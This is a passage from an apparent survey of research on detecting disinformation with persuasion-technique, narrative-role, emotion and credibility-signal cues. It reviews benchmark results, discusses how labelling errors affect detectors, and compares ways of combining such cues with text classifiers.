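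The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, without any training examples. It was less accurate than XLM-RoBERTa on the three main groups, at 70%. On the detailed roles, its micro F1 was 0.38, and its macro F1 was higher than XLM-RoBERTa's, at 0.31. The researchers suggest that XLM-RoBERTa had too few examples of the rare roles to learn them, whereas GPT-4o did not depend on examples. In English, GPT-4o was the more accurate model on the main groups, placing 83% of mentions correctly compared with 69% for XLM-RoBERTa.

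A 2025 competition used an enlarged version of the corpus, with 1,779 articles and 7,396 mentions. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 35 teams on the role task. The score was the *exact match ratio*, the share of mentions for which a system gives exactly the right set of detailed roles. If an article casts someone as both guardian and peacemaker, a system that labels them only as a guardian gets no credit for that mention.

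| Language | Human agreement (alpha) | Best exact match | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.460 | 0.413 | 0.038 |
| Russian | 0.436 | 0.565 | 0.051 |
| Bulgarian | 0.733 | 0.516 | 0.040 |
| Portuguese | 0.467 | 0.593 | 0.047 |
| Hindi | 0.489 | 0.468 | 0.057 |

The best systems are about eight to thirteen times as good as guessing, but they get the full answer wrong for between four and six mentions in ten. Annotators agreed most in Bulgarian, but the best score is in Portuguese, so human agreement doesn't predict which language is easiest for the systems. One team won in English, Portuguese and Russian. It translated all the training data into English to get more examples of rare roles, fine-tuned several language models and used another model to combine their answers. The same team scored only 0.294 in Hindi.

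The main role groups are much easier to label than the detailed roles. Mahmoud, Xie and Nakov (2025), in *BERTastic at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, describe a system that put 78% of the Hindi mentions in the right main group but matched the detailed roles exactly for only 44%.

The organisers gave all of these systems the list of mentions. A detector that works on raw text must first find the people and organisations itself, and it cannot assign a role to any it misses. *FRaN-X* (2025) uses one model to find mentions and assign their main roles at the same time, tagging each token as the beginning of a mention, inside one or outside any. A second model then chooses the detailed role, so the first model's mistakes carry over.

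Luo and colleagues label only whether anybody in the text plays a role from each of six categories, but their definitions also include unnamed groups, which Mahmoud and colleagues left out. The scores for Mahmoud and colleagues' corpus are therefore weak evidence of how accurate Luo and colleagues' role labels are, particularly on tweets about COVID-19, which resemble neither war reporting nor climate news.

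### Emotion

Accuracy is harder to measure for emotion cues because the label concerns an effect on the reader. Luo and colleagues gave their four language models a definition of each emotion and asked for a yes or no, with a sentence explaining how the post's language might be intended to make the reader feel that way. All their prompts told the models to answer "no" when unsure, which should reduce false alarms but increase missed cases. They do not report how the models' labels compared with human emotion labels or how often the four models agreed with one another.

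One of their examples shows why a human comparison matters. A tweet about the pandemic opens with the hashtag "Hope", mentions that a vaccine is a year away, and then turns to AIDS and a marginalised community. Their system labels it with hope and sadness, and the researchers attribute the hope to the mention of a vaccine. But a vaccine that is a year away could just as easily make a reader anxious, and the label may simply reflect the hashtag. A panel of readers could settle this, but agreement among language models could not, since the same word might influence all of them.

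Word lists are a more transparent alternative. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score English text on 15 dimensions of persuasion, one of which is the emotional intensity of the language. Many of the scores depend on how often words from a list occur. If there are $r$ matches per 100 tokens, the score is

$$1 - e^{-0.5r},$$

which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Two matches per 100 tokens give 0.63. Anyone can trace the score back to particular words, and the same text always gets the same score, which language models do not guarantee.

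However, word lists cannot distinguish an insult from a report that condemns it. Their scores also depend on the length of the text. If "poisoning" and "corrupt" were on a list, the 35-word Greenmoor post would score about 0.94, while a 700-word article with the same two words would score 0.13.

### How labelling errors reach the detector

Labelling errors make a cue look less useful than it is. Suppose a labeller reports a cue in a share $s$ of the texts that contain it and, wrongly, in a share $f$ of those that don't. If the cue is really present in a share $p$ of texts, the labeller reports it in a share

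$$f + (s-f)\,p.$$

Labelling errors multiply the difference in a cue's frequency between false and true texts by $s - f$, where $s$ is the share of texts containing the cue that the labeller flags and $f$ is the share of texts without the cue that it flags by mistake. Suppose two equally useful cues are each present in 70% of false texts and 40% of true ones. If the labeller is good at detecting the first cue, with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, it flags the cue in 64.5% of false texts and 39% of true ones, and a detector using only that cue would be right 63% of the time on balanced data. If the labeller is poor at detecting the second, with $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, the rates are 38% and 26%, and the detector would be right only 56% of the time. In an experiment, the first cue would rank well above the second, although only the labelling differs.

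Labelling errors weaken rare cues most. A technique that appears in 10% of false texts and 1% of true ones, a ratio of ten to one, is strong evidence that a text is false. If the labeller finds a fifth of the real cases and wrongly reports the technique in 2% of the other texts, it will report the technique in 3.8% of false texts and 2.2% of true ones, a ratio of less than two to one. Loaded language and name calling are the most common techniques and among the most consistently labelled, so they have an advantage in any ranking of useful cues. Whataboutism could be a better sign of disinformation than either and still rank near the bottom.

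Errors can also create a signal where none exists. Suppose a technique is present in 40% of both true and false texts. On the true texts, the labeller detects it in 80% of those that contain it ($s = 0.8$) and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't ($f = 0.1$), so it reports the technique in 38% overall. On the false texts it reports the technique more readily, perhaps because it recognises the hoax, with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. It then reports the technique in 54%, and the 16-point gap comes entirely from the labeller.

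Luo and colleagues' system can make errors both when language models label the training texts and when small networks on top of RoBERTa learn to reproduce those labels. If the language models found 70% of the real cases and the networks reproduced 60% of those, 42% of the real cases would be labeled correctly at both steps. The researchers measured the second step by comparing the networks' output with the language models' labels, for each language model alone and for a combination that softens labels on which the models disagree.

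| Source of the labels | Macro F1, reproducing the labels | Macro F1, detecting disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.503 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.323 | 0.822 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.257 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 0.429 | 0.839 |
| All four combined | 0.449 | 0.842 |

The networks reproduced GPT-5 mini's labels about twice as well as Grok's, but detection was slightly better with Grok's labels. The order of the detection scores means little, because they span only two points and the complete system's score varies by about one point (one standard deviation) from run to run.

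Luo and colleagues argue that softened labels are useful despite being harder to match, because they keep the networks from learning doubtful cases too firmly. That could explain the combined system's result but not the result with Grok's labels, which were used alone. Another possibility is that the networks pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and a probability can be informative even when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Or the detector may gain mainly from the extra trainable parts that came with the labels, and depend little on what the labels mean. Training the same system on scrambled labels would help distinguish these explanations. If detection stayed at about 0.84, the gain could not come from the labels' accuracy.

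## What the cues reveal on their own

Testing how well the labels alone separate disinformation from reliable information is more direct than scrambling them. If they separate the two classes poorly, they can add little to a classifier that already uses the text.

### Nine corpora and a sentence count

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran their classifier for the 23 persuasion techniques over nine corpora, leaving out tweets because they wanted longer texts. Each corpus has two classes, such as conspiracy theories and ordinary articles. They reduced each text to a few numbers and measured how much the distributions of those numbers differed between the two classes, without training a detector.

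Take a text with $N$ sentences, $S$ of which contain at least one technique. Let $L$ be the number of technique labels over all the sentences and $T$ the number of different techniques. The three most reliable features were

$$\text{density} = \min\left(\frac{L}{N}, 1\right), \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \min\left(\frac{T}{6}, 1\right).$$

The Greenmoor post has three sentences, six sentence-level labels and five different techniques. Its density and spread are both 1, and its diversity is 0.83. If a 30-sentence news report quotes the post in full and has no other labels, its density is 0.2 and its spread is 0.1. Its diversity is still 0.83 because the diversity formula does not include length. The researchers also computed density and spread per character.

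For each feature they drew one histogram per class, with 20 bars. If $p_i$ is the share of the target class (the conspiracy theories, say) that falls in bar $i$, and $n_i$ is the share of the other class, the distance between the histograms is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |n_i - p_i|.$$

The distance $d$ is 0 when the histograms coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. A detector that uses only this feature is most accurate when it predicts, for each bar, the class with the larger share there. On balanced data its accuracy is then $(1+d)/2$, so a distance of 0.4 means at most 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

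In two of the corpora, texts of the target class had on average almost twice as many sentences as the others, which probably has more to do with how the corpora were collected than with disinformation. The researchers therefore used sentence count as a control, since a persuasion feature that does not outperform it adds little.

| Corpus | Target class | Best persuasion feature | Its distance | Distance for sentence count |
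|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Conspiracy theories | Density | 0.436 | 0.123 |
| COVID-DISINFO | Conspiracy theories | Density | 0.503 | 0.372 |
| QProp | Propaganda | Diversity | 0.496 | 0.324 |
| HND, labelled by article | Hyperpartisan news | Diversity | 0.492 | 0.367 |
| HND, labelled by outlet | Hyperpartisan news | Spread | 0.292 | 0.090 |
| FANG-COVID (German) | Fake news | Density | 0.524 | 0.244 |
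| Kaggle | Fake news | Density | 0.363 | 0.310 |
| Spanish fake news | Fake news | Density | 0.314 | 0.273 |
| FakeNewsCorpus | Fake news | Diversity | 0.109 | 0.286 |

On LOCO, the density of persuasion techniques could support an accuracy of about 72% on balanced data, against 56% for the sentence count. On FakeNewsCorpus the order reverses, with 55% for the best persuasion feature and 64% for the sentence count. The Spanish corpus falls in between, at 66% against 64%. It has only 971 texts, and the distance between two random halves of a corpus that size, spread evenly over 20 histogram bars, would be about 0.11 by chance alone, so a difference of 0.04 in distance between the two features means little. On the Kaggle corpus, the sentence count is marginally ahead by a second distance measure.

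The persuasion features clearly beat the control in the five corpora of conspiracy theories, propaganda and hyperpartisan news, but in only one of the four fake-news corpora. Conspiracy theories, propaganda and hyperpartisan articles all argue for something, and the 23 techniques describe ways of arguing, whereas the label "fake" concerns accuracy. Nikolaidis and colleagues similarly conclude that the techniques may help an analyst find passages worth checking but do not settle whether those passages are true.

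FakeNewsCorpus is also a poor test. It labels articles by outlet rather than individually, and the researchers had to reduce its many categories to two. They put satire and political articles, which are full of loaded language, in the same class as reliable news. A better corpus might show more separation between the two classes. FANG-COVID does, although all its texts are about the pandemic.

Where diversity ranks first, the result needs some caution, because a longer text has more room for different techniques. Length cannot explain the whole result in QProp, where density per character reaches 0.461, well above the score for sentence count. The margin is smaller in the article-labelled HND corpus, where the best length-adjusted feature, spread, reaches 0.441, compared with 0.367 for sentence count.

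### Taking techniques away

Loaded language and name calling make up 42% of the labelled passages in the corpus used to build the classifier. When Nikolaidis and colleagues removed both and measured the distances again, every corpus lost some separation. Most of it remained in the corpora where it had been clear, with the best distance falling from 0.436 to 0.404 on LOCO, from 0.496 to 0.468 on QProp and from 0.524 to 0.496 on FANG-COVID. The Kaggle and Spanish corpora, where separation had been marginal, lost their advantage over sentence count. The best distance fell from 0.363 to 0.249 on Kaggle, below the distance for sentence count, and to 0.275 on the Spanish corpus, level with it.

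Removing one technique at a time on four of the corpora gave more mixed results. Name calling mattered a great deal. Casting doubt and causal oversimplification helped in all four corpora, and repetition either helped or made no difference. Loaded language helped in only some, which is odd because it is so similar to name calling. One explanation is that density adds all techniques together. If journalists in a corpus use charged words about as often as propagandists do, counting those words adds noise and makes differences in the other techniques harder to detect.

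The pattern was different on FANG-COVID, where appeals to authority and fear contributed noticeably. The researchers suggest that this reflects the supposed experts and frightening claims in arguments about COVID-19.

The quality of the labels limits what these rankings can show. Nikolaidis and colleagues reprint scores for each technique from an earlier evaluation of a similar classifier. Its F1 was 0.52 for name calling and 0.50 for loaded language, but 0.17 for causal oversimplification and zero for red herrings. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about red herrings. The result for causal oversimplification is harder to interpret because only about 16% of the words that the classifier flagged as this technique were flagged correctly. Some other pattern that the classifier mistakes for causal oversimplification may separate the classes.

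They also tried counting techniques only in sentences that contained a named entity, such as a person, organisation or place, because they expected those sentences to be more persuasive. Separation got worse on all four corpora they tested. The density distance fell from 0.436 to 0.346 on LOCO and from 0.361 to 0.194 on Kaggle. A good part of the rhetoric is therefore in sentences without named entities. This matters for narrative roles too, because Mahmoud and colleagues' annotators skipped unnamed groups.

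### What a single label is worth

Modzelewski and colleagues counted how often their five language models found each of the six persuasion strategies in their test sets. On average, the models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. By Bayes' rule, this 20-point gap would be of little use to a fact-checker.

Suppose a third of incoming texts are disinformation. Among 300 texts, 100 are disinformation and 92 of those contain a strategy. Of the 200 credible texts, 144 do as well. A text in which the model finds persuasion therefore has a probability of being disinformation of

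$$\frac{92}{92 + 144} \approx 0.39.$$

The label raises the probability that a text is disinformation from 33% to 39%. If only 5% of texts are disinformation, it raises the probability to about 6%. Whatever the starting probability, the label multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates, 0.92/0.72, or about 1.3.

The absence of persuasion is more informative. Only 8% of the disinformation uses no persuasion strategy, against 28% of the credible texts, so finding none lowers the probability that a text is disinformation from 33% to about 12.5%. This could help a newsroom decide which texts to check last, but those would include any disinformation written without persuasion strategies.

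Individual persuasion strategies predict the true class much better than the presence of any persuasion at all. Modzelewski and colleagues report the Matthews correlation between each strategy and the true class. This correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a perfect mismatch.

| Strategy | Average over five models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
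| Attack on reputation | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| Simplification | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| Distraction | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Call | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.12 |
| Justification | −0.07 | −0.22 to 0.15 |

About 35% of the test texts are disinformation. If the models found manipulative wording in half of all the test texts, a correlation of 0.57 would mean that it appeared in roughly 88% of the disinformation and 29% of the credible texts. Finding it would raise the probability that a text is disinformation from one-third to about 60%, or from 5% to about 14%. Manipulative wording is therefore useful evidence, but when disinformation is rare, most of the flagged texts would still be credible.

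Calls and justifications do not separate the classes, because campaigners of every kind use slogans and honest reporting cites experts. Justification also groups techniques that may be associated with opposite classes. On FANG-COVID, appeals to fear and appeals to authority both helped to tell the classes apart, but a single yes-or-no label for the whole strategy can hide their separate effects.

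Among the four useful strategies, simplification has the correlation with disinformation that varies most between labelling models. It ranges from 0.30 with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, to 0.61 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Both models labelled the same texts, so the difference comes entirely from the labelling. Simplification is the best of the six cues with GPT-4o mini's labels and the fourth best with Llama's.

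### Logic and evidence against emotion and story

*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) goes further and trains a classifier on such labels. The system asks GPT-4o mini to score a text from 0 to 1 on 19 scales. Four concern how language is used: emotional loading, attempts to direct the reader, references that support a claim and references that dispute one. Four come from the study of folktales and score whether a text has a threatening antagonist, a benevolent helper, a turning point and a punishment. Seven cover logical fallacies and two cover statistical reasoning. The last two are irony and the model's direct judgement of whether the text is false or misleading.

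The corpus has 764 texts, 395 of them false. Most are social media posts that the researchers collected and labelled themselves, without independent annotators, and the rest are articles checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The system averages each text's 19 scores over three rounds of scoring and puts them into a logistic regression. A text-only detector uses the same formula as its last step, but applies it to the text encoding. The system has one regression for texts of up to 80 words and another for longer texts.

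On held-out texts the macro F1 was 0.788 for short texts and 0.793 for long ones. The classifier got 75 of 95 short texts and 46 of 58 long ones right, and with so few texts the margin of error is roughly 8 points for the short texts and 10 for the long ones. About a fifth of the true texts in each group were wrongly flagged as false. At that rate, if 5% of posts were false, about one flagged post in six would actually be false. The system also sorts its scores into six bands, each with a verdict, and nine of the 28 texts in the "likely true" band were false.

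Each regression weight measures how much the verdict shifts when a score rises by one standard deviation. Positive weights shift it towards misinformation. The largest weights are listed below.

| Kind of score | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and evidence | Supporting references, −1.09; confusing correlation with causation, +1.03; internal contradiction, +0.84 | Disputing references, −1.46 |
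| Emotion and narrative | None of the top three | Emotional language, +1.18; turning point, +0.74 |
| Direct judgement of falsity | Not in the top three | +1.08 |

In short texts, the logic and evidence scores are the strongest predictors of misinformation. In the regression, a one-standard-deviation rise in the causation score multiplies the odds of misinformation by about 2.8, and the same rise in the supporting references score divides them by about 3. The pattern also holds when each score is tested on its own. In the training data, a false short text scores higher than a true one on internal contradiction in roughly 85% of pairs. Emotional language is the only one of the 19 scores that does not reach the strictest level of statistical significance.

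The helper score, which measures how far a text presents its author or its own side as benevolent, was higher in true short texts than in false ones, so the presence of a hero does not by itself indicate disinformation. Narrative and emotion matter more in long texts, where a writer has room to build a story. The turning-point score separated true from false long texts almost as well as the causation score, and the antagonist score was among the five scores that most influenced verdicts on the test set.

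These weights are hard to interpret because the scores are correlated. In short texts, the scores for emotional language and for attempts to direct the reader have a correlation of 0.92. The other scores together account for about 99% of the variation in the directing score. GPT-4o mini may be basing many of its scores on one overall judgment of the text.

When inputs overlap this much, a regression can give two of them large weights of opposite sign. For example, false texts score higher on disputing references than true ones do, yet this cue's weight in long texts is strongly negative. Spitale and Germani suggest that once the other scores have accounted for the manipulative texts, what remains in this one is evidence-based criticism, as in good journalism. With these weights, a long text one standard deviation above average on both emotional language and disputing references is rated slightly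 *less* suspicious than an average one, so the emotion weight of +1.18 alone doesn't show how important emotion is.

A larger difficulty is that one of the system's inputs is a direct judgement of whether the text is false, which carries the third-largest weight for long texts. The researchers say their system measures the form of a text, not its truth. But GPT-4o mini can base this judgement on information about a hoax from its training, and the classifier's score then reflects that information as well as the rhetoric.

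Spitale and Germani's published results allow a rough estimate of how much the other scores add to the direct judgement. The classifier and the direct judgement agreed on 122 of the 153 test texts, and the classifier was right on about 99 of those. They disagreed on the other 31, where the classifier was right 22 times and the direct judgement 9 times. The direct judgement alone was therefore right on about 108 texts, or 71%, and the full classifier on 121, or 79%.

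So the other scores, together with the training, add around 8 points here. That overstates the contribution of the rhetorical scores, because the classifier learnt its weights and cut-off from more than 600 labelled texts, while the direct judgement had a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Removing the direct judgement from the inputs would not remove its influence either, because it correlates with the causation score at 0.84 in short texts and 0.87 in long ones. Judging whether a post confuses correlation with causation often requires some knowledge of the actual causes.

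### Signals that journalists look for

Persuasion techniques are one type of what researchers call *credibility signals*, features that help people judge how far to trust a text. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* describes detectors for five of them: persuasion techniques, framing, genre, subjectivity and signs of machine-generated text. Other signals concern a text's sourcing, such as whether it cites documents.

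*Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) presents PASTEL, a detector built from 19 credibility signals. Most of the signals come from a working group of the web standards organisation W3C. For each article, a version of the language model Llama 2 answers 19 separate questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure", such as whether the article makes claims about correlation and causation, uses polarising language or lacks citations of experts. Each "yes" counts against the article.

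PASTEL combines the answers without labels showing which articles are false. It fits a statistical model to the pattern of answers across all the articles, treating the unknown truth of each article as a hidden cause of its answers. The model estimates how much weight to give each signal and which signals duplicate one another. A simple majority vote would give good and poor signals equal weight and count two near-identical signals as separate evidence.

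The researchers compared this with asking the same Llama model only whether the article contains misinformation, and with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on labelled articles from the same dataset. The scores are macro F1.

| Dataset | One direct question | 19 signals (PASTEL) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
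| FakeNewsAMT (politics) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Celebrity (celebrities) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The signals beat the direct question on every dataset, by 21 points on average. This is better evidence for the signals than anything in the FakeSpotter results, because the direct question is not one of the inputs. It also weakens the idea that the language model merely recognises famous hoaxes, since such a model should have answered the direct question well. However, two signals may lead the model to use outside knowledge, because nobody can tell from an article alone whether reputable outlets also reported the story or whether the sources it cites are trustworthy.

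RoBERTa, trained on labelled examples and given the text itself, scored a further 11 points higher on average. Its lead was 16 points on PolitiFact, although the articles there average about 2,600 tokens and RoBERTa can take in only 512. This advantage depended on having training data from the same dataset. When Leite and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on the other three, its average score fell to 0.46, while PASTEL scored 0.75 in the same test.

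All 19 signals were more frequent in misinformation, and 12 had a statistically significant association with it in all four datasets. The six strongest were missing citations of documents, a headline that misrepresents the article, missing evidence, sensationalism, missing expert citations and a story that other reputable outlets had not reported. Four of the six are about sourcing, and only sensationalism is about stirring emotion. Polarising language had a significant association only in the political datasets. Impoliteness, which covers insults and name calling, had one in PolitiFact and GossipCop, and calls to action had one only in GossipCop.

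Removing signals one at a time made little difference, because the remaining signals compensated. Leaving out document citations lowered the score by 1.1% on average, and leaving out sensationalism lowered it by 0.9%. Some rhetorical signals did slight harm. On PolitiFact, the score rose by 2.0% without polarising language and by 1.6% without emotional valence (strongly positive or negative language). These changes are about the size of the variation between test runs, so they show that this detector could work without emotion, but not that emotion misleads a detector.

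PASTEL missed about a third of the misinformation and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the genuine articles. The false articles it caught triggered 7.6 signals on average, compared with 0.9 for those it missed. In the missed articles, the model did not detect emotional language, clickbait, or a lack of evidence or experts. A detector that uses only these signals cannot distinguish a false article written this way from a genuine one.

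Sourcing could still appear to outperform emotion only because language models judge evidence more leniently in stories they classify as true. Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026) offer a check in *Fake News Theories*, because their measure of evidence needs no language model. It uses counts of links, quotations, dates and phrases such as "according to", along with the share of links that lead to trusted kinds of site, such as government pages. They also turned nine other ideas from psychology and communication research into features, including negative sentiment, confident wording, urgency and repetition. They then trained a classifier on each feature alone, using RECOVERY, a dataset of COVID-19 news.

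Each classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen text from one class above a randomly chosen text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Evidence was the strongest single feature, at 0.742, followed by confident wording, at 0.709. Combining features helped little. The best set of three, which added urgency to these two, reached 0.745, and all ten reached 0.791.

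Counting quotations doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the story, but the count does vary with house style. News agencies attribute nearly everything, so the feature may partly identify the kind of outlet. Information about the outlet can strongly affect a classifier. When Cao and colleagues included the publisher's name, it accounted for 97% of the total feature importance on GossipCop and 46% on RECOVERY. They warn that this may reflect how publishers and labels are correlated in these datasets. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes an earlier system, tested on English and Chinese data, in which contextual features also consistently outperformed content features.

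The ranking of the ten features differed greatly from one dataset to another. Between RECOVERY and a general collection of fake and real news, the rank correlation was 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Urgency, for example, mattered more in the general collection.

Cao and colleagues also trained the same type of classifier on the weighted frequencies of the words in each text. It reached an AUC of 0.955, against 0.791 for the ten features. Some of that gap must come from real information that the ten features miss, and some probably comes from vocabulary peculiar to the dataset, such as topics and names that happen to go with one label. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because both classifiers were trained and tested on articles from the same collection.

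## Adding one kind of cue to a text classifier

Cues that do worse than the words alone, as Cao and colleagues' ten features did, can still improve a classifier when added to the words. The cleanest test is to train the same classifier twice, once on the text alone and once on the text plus one kind of cue. Few published experiments do exactly this. Some compare classifiers that also differ in other ways, and others add readers' comments or images along with the cue.

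### Four ways to join a cue to a text

Let $c$ be the list of cue values, such as 1 for anger and 0 for hope. *Concatenation* is the simple method mentioned earlier, which appends $c$ to the text encoding $v$. A classifier with a single layer then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot v + u \cdot c + b),$$

where $u$ holds the weights of the cues. An anger label then raises the score by the same amount in every text, whether the text is a conspiracy post or a flood victim's letter. A hidden layer between the joined list and the output removes this restriction.

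*Gating* uses the text and the cues together to decide how much of each to pass on:

$$g = \sigma(W[v;c]), \qquad z = g \odot v + (1-g) \odot Mc.$$

Here $[v;c]$ is the joined list, $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $M$. The classifier receives $z$. In opinion columns, where anger is normal, the gate can learn to reduce the anger cue. *KEN* (Zhu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) instead has several parallel networks for different emotional types of news, and its gate uses the emotion features to set how much each network contributes.

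*Attention* uses the cue to choose which words count. The network turns the cue into a query $q$, and each token $h$ into a key $k_h$ and a value $u_h$, all of them lists of $d$ numbers. It then computes

$$z = \sum_h a_h u_h, \qquad a_h = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_h/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

For the Greenmoor post, a query for attacks on reputation could put most of the weight on "corrupt bosses". Luo and colleagues use attention in this way to join all three kinds of cue to the text. *Label Noise-Resistant Mean Teaching* (2022) applies attention to the emotions in an article and in users' reports about it, so the system can't be used until readers have reacted.

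*Multi-task training* does not need the cue as an input. The network learns to predict both the class and the cue from the text, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{cue}},$$

where each $L$ is a prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the cue. The finished detector needs no separate labeller, although labelling errors in the training data still affect it.

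Zhu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SEER*, add an emotion term to the training objective of a detector for posts with images. The system gives each post a positivity score $g$ between 0 and 1 and converts it into a probability that the post is real:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,g + \frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha-\beta}\,(1-g).$$

$\alpha$ is the probability that a real post is positive in tone, and $\beta$ is the probability that a fake one is. For posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, they are set to 0.45 and 0.30. On balanced data, a wholly positive post therefore has a 60% chance of being real, a wholly negative one has a 44% chance, and a guess based only on tone would be right 57.5% of the time. Both parts of the training objective compare a prediction with the true-or-fake label, and neither uses an emotion label, so the score need not measure emotion.

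### Emotion in the post and in the comments

Early detectors used word lists to measure emotion. Emoratio, a feature from 2019, is the number of negative words in a text divided by the number of positive ones. EmoCred, from the same year, covers several emotions and the emotional intensity of each word. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes how EmoCred concatenates these features with the text, and how the later FakeFlow system tracks emotional content through an article.

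*Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) added the emotions of readers. "Publisher emotion" is the emotion a post expresses, and "social emotion" is the emotion it arouses, measured from its first 100 comments. An earlier system, EFN, also had separate modules for posts and comments, according to the review *Emotion Detection for Misinformation* (2023). Zhang and colleagues' new element was the gap between publisher and social emotion, which they included because some fake posts were cheerful while the replies were angry.

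The system describes each English text with 52 numbers and each Chinese text with 66. The numbers come from an emotion classifier, word lists, a sentiment score, and counts of features such as emoticons, punctuation and pronouns. The word-list scores depend on nearby words, so "not very joyful" lowers the joy score. The system concatenates these numbers with the text encoding and passes the result through a hidden layer.

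The researchers tested this on 446 English rumours from Twitter and Reddit (RumourEval-19) and on two collections of Weibo posts. The larger collection, Weibo-20, has 6,362 posts and includes the smaller one. They removed near-duplicates from the smaller collection because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising rumours it had seen in training. This cut the collection's fake posts from 2,312 to 1,355. On Weibo-20, they also trained the detector on older posts and tested it on the newest fifth.

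The table shows macro F1 for two detectors, BiGRU and BERT, using text alone and with emotion features added. BiGRU is a small network that processes text word by word in both directions, and BERT is the 2018 language model that RoBERTa refines.

| Detector | Emotion features | RumourEval-19 | Weibo-16 | Weibo-20 | Weibo-20, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | None | 0.269 | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.680 |
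| BiGRU | From the post | 0.310 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.681 |
| BiGRU | From post and comments | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.701 |
| BERT | None | 0.272 | 0.824 | 0.900 | 0.722 |
| BERT | From the post | 0.312 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.705 |
| BERT | From post and comments | 0.346 | 0.867 | 0.915 | 0.734 |

Emotion features from the post alone add at most 0.3 points to BiGRU on the Weibo tests. They add 2.6 points to BERT on Weibo-16 but lower its score by 1.1 points on Weibo-20 and by 1.7 when the split is by date, although the researchers write that every component improves the detectors. The gains of about four points on RumourEval-19 mean little because its test set has only 81 posts in three classes (fake, real and unverified), and without emotion features both detectors score below random guessing, which would score about 0.31.

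The older features, Emoratio and EmoCred, were no more reliable. Including them gives 18 comparisons on the three Weibo tests that use only the post. The score rose in ten and fell in eight, and the average change was a drop of about half a point. The paper does not report the number of training runs, so some of the small changes may be chance.

Adding emotion from the comments raised the score every time, by between 1.2 and 4.3 points on the Weibo tests, because the comments' emotions were more predictive than the post's. Under Zhu and colleagues' settings, a classifier that used only emotion features scored 0.573 on Weibo-20 with the post's emotions and 0.754 with the comments' emotions.

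Readers often judge in their comments whether a post is true. Under a fake post celebrating the resignation of Japan's prime minister, for example, readers warned the author not to believe rumours. Lühring and colleagues' Austrian participants likewise got angry at stories they had recognised as false. Some of the emotion features may also measure doubt more than emotion. When Zhang and colleagues removed one type of feature at a time from the emotion-only classifier, performance on Weibo-16 fell most without the group that counts emoticons, punctuation and pronouns. That group includes question marks, which commenters may use to ask whether a post is true.

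The emotion features also helped a detector that already used the comments. They raised the score of HSA-BLSTM, a 2018 recurrent network, from 0.849 to 0.908 on Weibo-16 and from 0.913 to 0.932 on Weibo-20. A more capable language model might get the same information from the comments without these features. The gain is not available when a story first appears, because nobody has commented yet.

### Emotion in posts with images

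Recent work on emotion has focused on posts that combine text and images, and text-only tests from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. In *AMPLE* (2024), removing the emotion elements from a detector for text and images lowered its F1 on the PolitiFact dataset at every training set size tested.

| Training examples ("shots") | F1 with emotion | F1 without emotion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 8 |
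| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Full training set | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4 |

The gain was larger with up to 16 examples than with 50 or more, which fits the argument about scarce data, though it did not fall steadily. With the full training set it was still four points, more than BERT gained from a post's emotions on any of the Weibo tests. Because the baseline also uses images, these results do not show how much emotion would add to text alone.

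In *TieFake* (2023), removing the author's likely emotion also made a text-and-image detector worse, but removing the text did far more damage.

SEER reached an accuracy of 0.929 on Weibo, compared with 0.908 for the best of ten earlier systems. This gain cannot be credited to emotion alone, because Zhu and colleagues also added automatic image captions and features from a model that matches images with text. KEN goes further and gives its detector evidence that GPT-4 retrieves from the web.

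### Persuasion features and propaganda

The largest reported gain from persuasion features is for a different label, propaganda. *Don't discuss* (Vorakitphan, Cabrio and Villata, 2021) classified individual sentences from news articles as propaganda or not and averaged the scores over five runs. The datasets were NLP4IF'19, with 293 training and 101 test articles, and SemEval-2020, with 371 training and 75 evaluation articles.

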